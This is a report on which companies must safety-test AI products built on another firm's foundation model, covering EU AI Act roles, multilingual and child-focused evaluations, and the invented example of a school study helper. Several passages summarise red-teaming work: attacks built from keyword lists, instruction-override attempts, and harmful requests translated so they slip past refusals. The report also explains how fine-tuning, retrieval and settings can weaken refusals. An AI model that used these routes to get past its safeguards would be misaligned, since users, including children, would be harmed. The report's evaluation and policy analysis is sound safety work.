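# Who must test an AI product for its own users: the duties of companies that build on foundation models

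## Who is who when a product is built on another company's AI model?

A foundation model, which EU law calls a general-purpose AI model, is a large AI model that one company trains for many uses and other companies build into their own products. The firm whose name appears on a homework helper or a customer-service chatbot often had no part in training the model inside it. The firm that trained the model will normally have tested it for dangers that any user might meet. Several laws and the contracts between the companies determine who, if anyone, must test it again for the users of a particular product, with their own languages, ages and reasons for using it. In Europe the main laws are the EU AI Act of 2024, which treats AI somewhat as product-safety law treats goods, and the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risks to their users.

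Researchers call the set of firms behind such products the AI supply chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped it in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 organisations that supply foundation models, ran automated searches month by month, and used a language model to identify relationships in more than 13,000 news articles, press releases, company blogs and reports. The map links about 9,700 organisations. They call a firm upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and they call the firm that receives it downstream. A firm can be both, as OpenAI is when it trains models, supplies them to others and runs its own chatbot. Because these sources omit private deals and cover large developers most densely, the map probably misses many of the small firms furthest downstream, which matter most for this report.

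### From the training run to the classroom

An invented company with ten employees sells a study helper, a chatbot that explains homework and sets practice questions, for pupils aged 11 to 15 in the UK and Ireland. Pupils can write to it in English, Polish or Urdu. Schools buy it for their classes, and some parents subscribe at home. The first version does not give marks that count towards a grade, search the web or let pupils share their chats with one another. The company has never trained a foundation model and pays a large developer to use one. It would be one of many education technology companies. *Assessment of the Education Technology (EdTech) Market in England* (Yitbarek, Hugill and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK government, analysed data on more than 1,000 of them, of all kinds.

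The chain behind the study helper starts with the developer, which gathers data, trains the model, tests it and puts it on sale. Other companies can then use the model in two main ways. The first is through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The study helper sends each pupil's question to the developer's servers and gets the model's answer back. The developer keeps the model and can update it or cut a customer off. The second is to download the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and run a copy. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, notes that a developer that releases its weights freely gives up direct control over what people do with them. Other firms may also be involved between the developer and the product. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that nearly all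 AI products depend on cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure for computing and storage. Specialist firms also sell data processing, fine-tuning or monitoring.

Next the company turns the model into a product. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes to it. The study helper's prompt might include the pupils' ages and instructions to give hints before answers and to direct a distressed child to an adult. The company attaches syllabuses and past exam papers, and its software looks up the relevant passages for each question, a technique called retrieval. It adds filters that screen what pupils write and what the model replies. It could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint work,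 in which the developer supplies the model and the computing while the downstream firm brings data and expertise. It cites two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data.

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) separates the model from the product by what the model's creator intends others to change. Under this definition, system prompts, retrieval and agents (programs that let a model carry out tasks) fall outside the model, so a test of the model alone does not cover them. The paper also notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether what a vendor sells as a "model" is one trained model or several components. The ten-person company may therefore not know whether its answers have already passed through the developer's filter.

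The last link in the chain may be an organisation that uses the product with the public, such as a school that gives the study helper to a class of 12-year-olds. When a family subscribes at home, no such organisation is involved.

### Provider, deployer, operator

The names for these companies change from one law to the next, and the same word can denote different links in the chain.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is an organisation "using an AI system under its authority". Both definitions are in *Article 3*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces with the amendments of July 2026. The large developer is therefore the provider of a model, the ten-person company is the provider of a system, and the school is the deployer.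 The Act also uses the term "downstream provider" for a company that integrates a model into a system, and the Austrian regulator RTR points out that the term applies whether the model is the company's own or somebody else's.

Many people who work on AI would call the ten-person company the deployer. Reed, Austria and colleagues also use the word this way in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), and call the Act's usage unhelpful, because they want a term for the intermediate firms that adapt a model for a narrower use. In their chain, the developer trains the model, the deployer adapts it, the user obtains output from it, and a recipient may feel the effects without having helped produce them.

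The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* defines the provider of a service by what it controls. The provider of a service on which users meet one another's content is the entity that controls who can use it. The provider of a search service is the entity that controls the search engine, and the provider of a service generated by a machine is the entity that controls the machine. These definitions do not depend on who trained a model or whose trademark is on the product.

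Some American states define these roles in their own laws. In the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), California's law on companion chatbots puts its duties on the "operator", meaning whoever makes such a chatbot platform available to a user in the state. Colorado repealed its AI Act in May 2026 and replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions. The new law is expected to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It requires the deployer to give a consumer an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If a bank uses AI software to refuse a loan, the deployer seems to be the bank rather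 than the firm that built the software.

| Where the terms come from | Trains the model | Offers a product built on it | Uses the product with the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | provider (of a model) | provider (of a system), also "downstream provider" | deployer |
| Reed and colleagues | developer | deployer | user |
| Teichmann | foundation model provider | integrator, or fine-tuner if it trains the model further | deployer |
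| Terms used here | model developer | downstream deployer | EU deployer, where the AI Act applies |

From here on, *model developer* means the company that trains a foundation model and supplies it to others, and *downstream deployer* means any company that offers users a product built on another company's model. *EU provider* and *EU deployer* keep their meanings from the AI Act. The ten-person company is a downstream deployer wherever it sells. It is also an EU provider because it sells in Ireland under its own name. An Irish school that uses the study helper is an EU deployer.

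### What counts as testing

"Testing" is almost as slippery a word as "deployer". Companies and regulators use it for several activities that produce quite different evidence.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models or track one model over time. Its value depends on whether the items measure the right thing. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, starts from the view that the main danger in tutoring is poorer learning rather than toxic content, because pupils can extract answers, abuse hints and game the system. A model could do very well on a toxic-language benchmark and still write pupils' essays on request.

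In a red-team exercise, testers try to get harmful or forbidden output from the model, as a determined or merely curious user might. Some teams now have a language model write the attacks. *EGS* (2026), a safety framework for educational models, instructs a model to combine each keyword on a list with three levels of intent and three areas of safety. The areas are universally condemned harms, such as terrorism; local law; and the development of minors, which includes topics such as self-harm and dangerous pranks. Each keyword gives at least nine test messages, so a list of 100 would give the study helper at least 900, or 2,700 once translated into all three of its languages.

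A risk assessment is a documented judgement of what harm a service may do and to whom. Under the AI Act's definition, the size of a risk depends on both the probability of the harm and its severity. A company can complete this assessment without sending the model a single message. *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards from England's Department for Education for firms that supply AI to schools and colleges, therefore treats risk assessment and testing separately. Under governance, the department expects a clear risk assessment for every product. Under design and testing, it expects trials with "a diverse and realistic range of potential users". A firm could do the first thoroughly and skip the second, so it matters which of the two a law requires.

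Re-evaluation means fresh safety testing of a model as configured in a product, for the people who will use that product. *EduZone* (2026), a framework for testing language models with school pupils and teachers in mind, illustrates what this configuration can involve. It used three system prompts of increasing strength. The weakest only gave the model an educational role, the next added an instruction to keep every response safe and appropriate, and the strongest also listed and defined the educational risks to avoid. *EduZone* also tried a filter that rejects any message that GPT-2 Large, an older language model, rates as too improbable, with the cut-off set to wrongly block 5% of harmless educational messages. Because GPT-2 learned almost entirely from English, the ten-person company would have to measure whether the same cut-off suits Polish or Urdu. It would have to measure again whenever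 the model changed, because the Department for Education expects suppliers to test new versions and new models before releasing them.

Monitoring begins after launch. In what the AI Act calls post-market monitoring, the provider collects and reviews experience from actual use so that it can immediately correct or prevent problems. For products that pupils use themselves, the Department for Education wants a log of prompts and responses, an alert to a school supervisor when a pupil reaches or tries to reach harmful content, and reports on how often pupils ask the system to do their thinking for them. Monitoring can catch problems that testers didn't anticipate, but only after a pupil has encountered them.

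### What each company knows

The model developer knows what went into the training data, including roughly how much of it was Polish or Urdu. It also knows which attacks succeeded in its own tests and how it responded to them, and it may have heard about failures in other customers' products. It knows before anyone else when it will change or retire the model. The ten-person company knows only as much of this as the developer tells it.

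The company, in turn, knows much that the developer cannot easily find out. It knows that the users are 11 to 15 years old and which of them write in Urdu. It wrote the system prompt, chose the documents and set the filters. It hears from teachers when an explanation is wrong or a reply upsets a child, and it knows whether pupils mostly use the helper in class or alone at home in the evening.

Reed and colleagues find this pattern throughout the supply chain. Developers understand their models' limits and failure modes but not how the models will eventually be used. The firms that adapt the models work closest to where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. Each side keeps some of what it knows confidential for commercial reasons. Some risks are unknown even to the firm that created them. Others arise only when one firm's work is combined with another's, and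 exchanging documents helps least with these. For example, if the developer's model tends to agree with users and the company's system prompt asks it to be encouraging, the study helper might praise wrong answers in maths, a problem neither company would have found in its own files.

The AI Act requires most model developers to provide documentation to the companies that build on their models. Teichmann likens this to a model card, a standard description of a model that ideally includes its known failure modes and its performance for different groups of people. The European Commission's summary of the required contents lists intended tasks and acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration instructions, and the type and origin of the data used in training and testing, but no safety results for particular age groups or languages.

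Schools have less information about the product than either company. In written evidence to the UK Parliament, the EDDS Institute described schools that are responsible for safeguarding and legal compliance but lack reliable, verifiable information about how the products work in practice. The Department for Education accepts in its standards, which are guidance and apply only to England, that firms further up the supply chain have to meet some of the requirements. It makes the supplier that deals directly with the school, rather than the school itself, responsible for assuring that they have. For the study helper, that supplier is the company with ten employees.

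## Why do a model developer's safety tests not settle the matter for every user?

A developer's safety test shows how one model, under one group of settings, answered a particular list of questions in particular languages. When a 12-year-old writes to the study helper in Urdu, through the company's system prompt and filters, the exchange may differ from the test in all of these respects. Whether the results still hold for that child is an empirical question, and researchers have mostly studied the effect of language. Tests built around children are newer and fewer, and some of the best-known findings on configuration (the settings, instructions and extra training that turn a model into a product) come from models that developers have since replaced.

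Most of the tests measure how often a model complies with requests it should refuse, such as a request for help with fraud. They miss cases where the model tries to help but gives a wrong answer. Those errors matter more to a parent asking how to treat a feverish child, or to a pupil revising for an exam.

### Medical questions in English and Hausa

Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, measured wrong answers instead of refusals. They wrote twelve questions in English about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and a fluent speaker wrote versions in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak across northern Nigeria and the Sahel. For each disease, one question asked for the treatment, one described a patient who needed urgent referral, one nudged the model towards a dangerous answer, and one asked whether a traditional remedy would be enough.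 In the nudging question about tuberculosis, a patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop the medicine. The standard course lasts six months, and stopping early is a main cause of drug resistance.

The team put the questions to six models. Five were small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters (weights), and could run on ordinary hardware without an internet connection, as they would have to in clinics with poor connectivity. Two of those five had extra medical training. The sixth was a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market, accessed through Google's API. Two fluent Hausa speakers independently scored all 128 responses against Nigerian treatment guidelines. Responses earned 2 points if correct, 1 if partially correct, 0 if wrong, missing or unintelligible, and −1 if actively harmful.

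The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The frontier model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and gave no harmful answers in either language.

The English scores poorly predicted which small models and which topics would score well in Hausa. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 both scored 1.83 in English, but in Hausa Gemma fell to 0.67 and Qwen to −0.33. Across all six models, sickle cell disease had the best English average of the three diseases, at 1.85, and the worst Hausa average, at −0.30. A company that used the English results to decide which disease its product could safely discuss with Hausa speakers would have chosen the one with the lowest Hausa scores.

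The models also failed in different ways. MedGemma, one of the two with medical training, timed out on most of the Hausa questions, and Llama 3.1 answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, an unrelated language. A patient would notice either problem. But Qwen and Llama gave the most harmful answers, and a patient has little chance of spotting a fluent answer that is wrong. The medical training gave no visible protection in Hausa. Oladimeji and colleagues hypothesize that this training was in English, but they had no access to the training data.

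The study is small, and some of its finer comparisons rest on one or two answers. Neither rater had clinical qualifications, and several calls to the frontier model failed. The raters also disagreed about harm. Their agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, mostly because one counted garbled replies to emergencies as harmful and the other did not. By the first count, 38% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful, against 5% in English. Under a rule the team wrote after seeing the disagreement, the Hausa figure was 25%. The second rater put the small models' Hausa average at 0.18, so it is unclear whether the average was below zero. Both raters found the wide gap between the small models and the frontier model.

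The experiment cannot show what caused that gap, because the small models differed from the frontier model in size, compression and, in some cases, developer. It does show that neither Hausa nor the medical questions were too hard for every language model. A developer could truthfully report good results for its best model in Hausa, or for its small model in English, but a clinic running the small model in Hausa could not rely on either result.

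### Ten languages and two models

Government testers found a smaller gap in a broader test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes this joint test by an international network of AI safety institutes and similar public bodies. Singapore's institute led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose weights can be downloaded, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. People who knew each language judged whether the responses were acceptable.

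On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The published results do not identify which model was which. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English, and the lag affected Mandarin and Japanese as well as languages with fewer resources. The weakest results were for attempts to override instructions, which at least one of the models handled acceptably only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points on a single category in Kiswahili, so one model's result was a poor guide to the other's, even in the same language.

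English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

Annotators also noticed failures that a count of refusals would miss. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. Asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's parent, one model gave a rambling answer that switched into English and discussed the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon. The network treats its figures as indicative because it ran the tests only once in most languages and had few annotators.

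The exercise also gives a reason to be careful with larger studies that use a language model to grade answers. The automatic grader's verdicts differed from the human judges' on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, often because the grader took a warning at face value. In a later exercise on AI agents, in English and eight other languages, the network used two automatic graders alongside human annotation, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The network also translated the system prompts into each task's language to see what difference that made. The same question arises for the ten-person company if it writes its instructions in English and a pupil replies in Polish.

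A small model can give no unsafe responses in an English test and still give them in other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one of the models in the Hausa study. The model gave no unsafe responses to 75 harmful requests in English, but when the same requests were put to it in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, 35 of its 375 responses (9.3%) were unsafe. Software did both the translation and the grading, so the exact rate is less reliable than the human-scored results above, but a company that tested only in English would have found no problem to investigate.

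### Why English gets the most attention

Models learn many languages early in training by predicting a huge body of text. Developers later teach them to refuse harmful requests, using much smaller sets of examples. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) notes that most of this safety data is in English. A model may therefore be able to converse in a language in which it has seen few examples of what to refuse.

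Safety researchers have concentrated on English too. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 300 papers and found that English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. The number of multilingual tests has grown since, but many still leave out low-resource languages, meaning those with little text available for training and testing. Mustafa and Wu found that only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed centred on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 benchmarks that measured general ability. Whether a language is called low-resource has little to do with its number of speakers. Researchers commonly apply the term to Bengali, which has about 230 million native speakers.

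Even where a safety dataset includes a language, it may leave out the most important subjects. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited datasets that developers cite as evidence of multilingual safety. In both groups of African languages they examined, they found no material by native writers on self-harm or sexual content, two of the subjects a school would care about most. A model could therefore pass safety tests in a dozen languages without anyone having tested how it responds when a child writes about self-harm in one of them.

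### When English is the weakest language

The largest of these studies suggests that the company can't simply expect a model to be somewhat less safe in every other language and add a margin. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses to harmful requests in ten languages. They tested 61 configurations of models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them the same models at different settings. A language model graded the responses, and its grades matched those of human checkers on 93 to 97% of a sample of 300.

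GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier studies would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 from Grok and all 4 from DeepSeek. Across its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok's rate was lower in Bengali because it did not understand the requests, and found incomprehension in only 2.2% of cases, too few to change the result.

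To separate the possible causes, they borrowed item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the candidates are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Their version is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely, and δ adjusts it for how that model behaves in the language. The opposing terms measure difficulty: β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the extra difficulty that remains for that request in that language. α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the total into a probability.

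The term τ makes extrapolation difficult because it differs from request to request. High values clustered in requests involving physical harms such as theft and weapons. Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. Zhang and colleagues also sent each request ten times and more often got a mixture of safe and unsafe answers in low-resource languages, so a tester who sent each request once could easily have recorded a pass.

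### When the user is a child

Testing a model in another language usually means checking whether it still meets the same standard, but the standard itself may change with the user's age. A frank answer about alcohol or extreme dieting might be appropriate for an adult and wrong for an 11-year-old.

Children in the UK are already more likely than adults to use chatbots. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published survey results on 24 November 2026 in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), by the online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, reports that Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Of the children who used the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports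 the 81% figure for ages 11 to 17 instead, and 64% for adults. It also reports that 35% of the children who used chatbots did so every day.

Among the children who used chatbots, 53% did so for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. In a class of 30 that matched these figures, about 24 pupils would have used a chatbot recently, 13 for schoolwork and 2 for company. The categories overlap, and a pupil can move from one to the other in one conversation. Children of the Digital Age gives the invented example of a child who finishes a maths exercise and then asks why a friend has stopped speaking to them. A company that tested its study helper only on maths would not know how it answers that question.

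The survey records what children say they do and doesn't establish whether the chatbots harmed them. Internet Matters' *Me, myself & AI* (2025), an earlier UK report, warned that chatbots may give children inaccurate information and said the long-term effects on children's development were unknown.

Researchers began to publish tests built around children's questions in 2025. In *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong put questions that a child might ask to six models under several system prompts, and found that how well the models refused unsuitable requests varied substantially. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) divides 200 prompts between ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. *SproutBench* (2025) tests 47 models with 1,283 prompts for three age bands from early childhood to 18. It found that models with higher scores for interactivity tended to have lower ones for age-appropriateness, which is a concern for a company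 that wants its homework helper to be lively and encouraging.

The 2026 frameworks *EGS* and *EduZone* cover the school setting, and *SafeTutors* examines whether pupils learn. Together, these tests show that researchers can measure suitability for children separately from general safety, and that models differ on it. They are weaker evidence about what happens to real children. Adults wrote or generated most of the prompts, and an 11-year-old with poor spelling may word the same worry quite differently. Much of this work also scores responses one at a time. *Children of the Digital Age* points out that a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends might come to depend on it, even though no single reply contains anything a filter would block. It adds that researchers have yet to establish how often this happens.

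Real conversations would help, but they are hard to obtain in full. In one review the group describes, researchers could read what young people had typed into various applications but not the replies. The ten-person company would have both sides of its own pupils' conversations. If it has the right to read them, it could have better evidence than most researchers.

### The same model in a different product

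Even for an English-speaking adult, the model inside a product may not behave like the model that the developer tested. Developers train a model to refuse requests by adjusting the same weights that hold everything else it has learned, and further training changes those weights again. A system prompt or a retrieved document does not change the weights, but it does change the text that the model responds to. Compression, or quantisation, stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The rounding errors are tiny, but they could change whether the model refuses a borderline request.

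In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary collections of instructions and answers that had no harmful purpose, and both models then complied with harmful requests more often. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the size of the effect in them is little guide to its size in current ones. But fine-tuning still changes a model's weights, so a company that fine-tunes a current model has reason to repeat the safety tests.

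A newer case shows how further training can damage a behaviour that nobody meant to change. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Indian company Gnani.AI adapted an Nvidia model for English and eight Indian languages. In the last stage of training, the company rewarded the model for correct results on four kinds of task, and its mathematics, science and instruction-following improved. None of the rewards depended on replying in the user's language. When the model was tested on finding answers in Indian-language passages, the share of its answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

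This is a failure of usefulness rather than refusal, and the company fixed it in a separate experiment by adding a reward for using the right language. But the same problem could easily arise in a study helper. If the ten-person company fine-tuned its model on English maths lessons, the maths scores might rise while the replies to Urdu-speaking pupils got worse, and only a test in Urdu would reveal the decline.

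A company can't assume that retrieval makes its product safer just because it chooses the documents. *RAG LLMs Are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and found that retrieval can make a model less safe, even when both the model and the documents are safe on their own. For example, a model may decline to explain a dangerous reaction when it has no documents, but explain it when given the relevant pages of a chemistry textbook and told to use them. Checking each document for harmful content would not catch this, because the problem comes from combining the model with the documents.

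Some of the choices that most affect safety look like minor technical settings. API customers can usually set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3 and report that higher settings generally produced more unsafe answers, although DeepSeek's rate varied only between 2.9% and 3.0%. Customers can often also choose whether a model reasons step by step before it replies, which is slower and usually more expensive. The eight Grok configurations without this reasoning gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of the English requests. The average for all 16 configurations was 22.0%, which implies about 9% for the eight with reasoning. A company that switched reasoning off to save money could therefore make its product much less safe, even if it kept the same system prompt.

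The evidence on compression is more limited. Gnani.AI plans to release a compressed version of its model, and Raj and colleagues report almost no average change across 32 benchmarks. That is reassuring about general quality, but an average over so many benchmarks can hide a change in any one of them. The Hausa study tested all five small models only in compressed form, so it can't show what effect compression had.

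A system prompt that gives the pupils' ages can also improve safety, but the developer's general test had no reason to include one. The *MinorBench* results suggest that such instructions make a difference but work better on some models than on others. A configured product may therefore score higher or lower than the unconfigured model did in the developer's test.

### Where results do carry over

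For the strongest current models, the gap between languages has become very small on some tests of refusal. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares scores on 670 English prompts with scores on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. A score of 1 is the safest possible. The combined score includes English, so it understates the gap between English and the other three languages. If each language supplied the same number of prompts, readers can calculate the average for those three from the two scores.

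| Model | English | All four languages | Other three (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Across the twelve models on the full list that were not already at the maximum, the average drop was 0.03. The differences between models are far larger than the differences between languages. A Polish-speaking pupil might well be better off with a model that does slightly worse outside English than with one that is equally poor in every language. A language model graded the test, so the network's warning about Japanese and Telugu applies here too.

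Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, found much the same when they repeated an older multilingual benchmark on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. In 81,900 responses, the gap for low-resource languages was within 1% for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2023, researchers testing GPT-4 with translated harmful requests succeeded 79% of the time. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites that figure alongside its own 9.3% for Llama. Those two numbers come from different models and methods, so they don't show a trend by themselves. Taken with the newer results, they fit the view that the large developers have closed most of this particular gap in their best models.

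There is also some evidence that results in one language help predict results in another. Zhang and colleagues left one language out of their data, then used their statistical model to predict which responses in that language would be safe. Given one safe and one unsafe response, the statistical model would rank them correctly 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also found that models that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse other kinds. A developer's tests are therefore a reasonable basis for choosing between models, and a company with little money could use them to decide where to test first.

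For the study helper, though, these good results cover only plainly harmful requests, mostly in translation, and the models that do best on them tend to be expensive. A company with ten employees may choose a smaller model to keep its price within a school's budget, and the Hausa study and the Llama test found problems in the smaller models. Pupils will also ask for explanations of fractions far more often than for instructions for committing crimes, and any test of refusal will count a fluent but wrong explanation in Urdu as safe.

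## What does the EU AI Act require, and of which company?

The EU AI Act requires a company to test its product before launch only if the product is a high-risk system, and the duty falls on the system's EU provider. For the study helper, that is the ten-person company. The model developer has other duties, but none requires it to find out how the finished product treats a 12-year-old who writes in Urdu. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus, moved their start from August 2026 to December 2027 for education and the other uses that the Act lists by name.

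The Act covers anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the seller is based. If the ten-person company had its office in Leeds, it would still count as a provider under the Act for its Irish customers. Pupils in UK schools get no rights from the Act, although they may benefit if the company tests one product for both markets.

### The company whose name is on the product

The July 2026 amendments did not change the definition of a provider, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the AI Act shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The ten-person company is therefore still the study helper's provider under the Act, although another firm trained the model.

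The provider also writes the description that determines how strictly the Act regulates the product. The intended purpose is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, or if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment. The study helper is not a regulated product, so it is high-risk only if its intended purpose is on the list.

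Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a school, a reseller or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and takes over the provider's duties, if it does any of three things. The first is putting its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. The second is making a "substantial modification" to such a system, which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan and that affects the system's compliance or alters its assessed purpose. The third is changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

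Schnurr (2026) applies these distinctions to invented cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, published the paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In one case, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department later uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the system to all its vacancies, or uses the vendor's settings to lower the cut-off for the shortlist.

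A company can also become the provider without technically changing the system it bought. In another of Schnurr's cases, a firm uses an API to send a general-purpose AI system a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The firm is now the provider of a high-risk recruitment system because it has given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the organisation becomes a provider in two other cases. In the first, an employer gives all its staff a general assistant, and some people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. In the second, lecturers use a general assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then grade the students' work by hand.

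The uncertainty affects schools that buy the study helper. A teacher might count its practice scores toward a pupil's final grade, even though the company sold it only for practice. The school may then have changed the product's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, with a duty to test it. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many EU deployers into providers and undermine the Act's aim of matching burdens to risks. A school would also struggle to run such tests because it can't see the system prompt or the model. In May 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to apply Article 25.

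### What the earlier supplier has to hand over

When a new provider takes over an AI system, the company that first sold it is no longer its legal provider but must help the new one. The Digital Omnibus specifies that the first provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. A list of known failures could save a company with ten employees months of work.

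The first provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that others are not to change its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can therefore keep its list of failures to itself by forbidding the uses for which its customers would most need the list. There is a reasonable argument for the exemption, since a firm that sells a general writing assistant should not have to support every customer who decides to mark exams with it. But the exemption still applies if a customer goes ahead anyway, and that customer then takes on the provider's duties without the supplier's help.

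This paragraph of Article 25 also concerns the first provider of an AI *system*, but many developers sell access to a *model*. Schnurr treats a language model as a system when it is in a chat-style product reached through an API. If a developer sells only the model, the company that builds on it is the first provider of a new system and has no earlier provider to ask for help.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Tools and components that a supplier gives the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not. A developer that releases a general-purpose model's weights for free therefore still needs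 an agreement with a company that builds a high-risk system on them, even if the company downloaded the weights without contacting the developer. The article does not explain how this is supposed to work.

Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one in Article 25(2), but a developer can still refuse to supply its model for high-risk uses. The article states the aim of the agreement but does not otherwise fix its content. The EU's AI Office may draft voluntary template contract terms. If a small company wants test access and a large developer offers only its standard contract, the two would have to work out the terms themselves.

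### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

The Act puts a separate set of duties on providers of general-purpose models, mainly to document the model and pass information to the companies that build on it. A company that fine-tunes such a model can become a provider itself. Under an indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, it becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses one third of the threshold at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk or, for a less powerful model, one third of the amount that the guidelines use to identify a general-purpose model. Its duties as a model provider cover only the modification.

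The study helper would fall far below this threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). If the company fine-tuned a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of lessons, it would use about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, one third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 500,000 times what the company would use.

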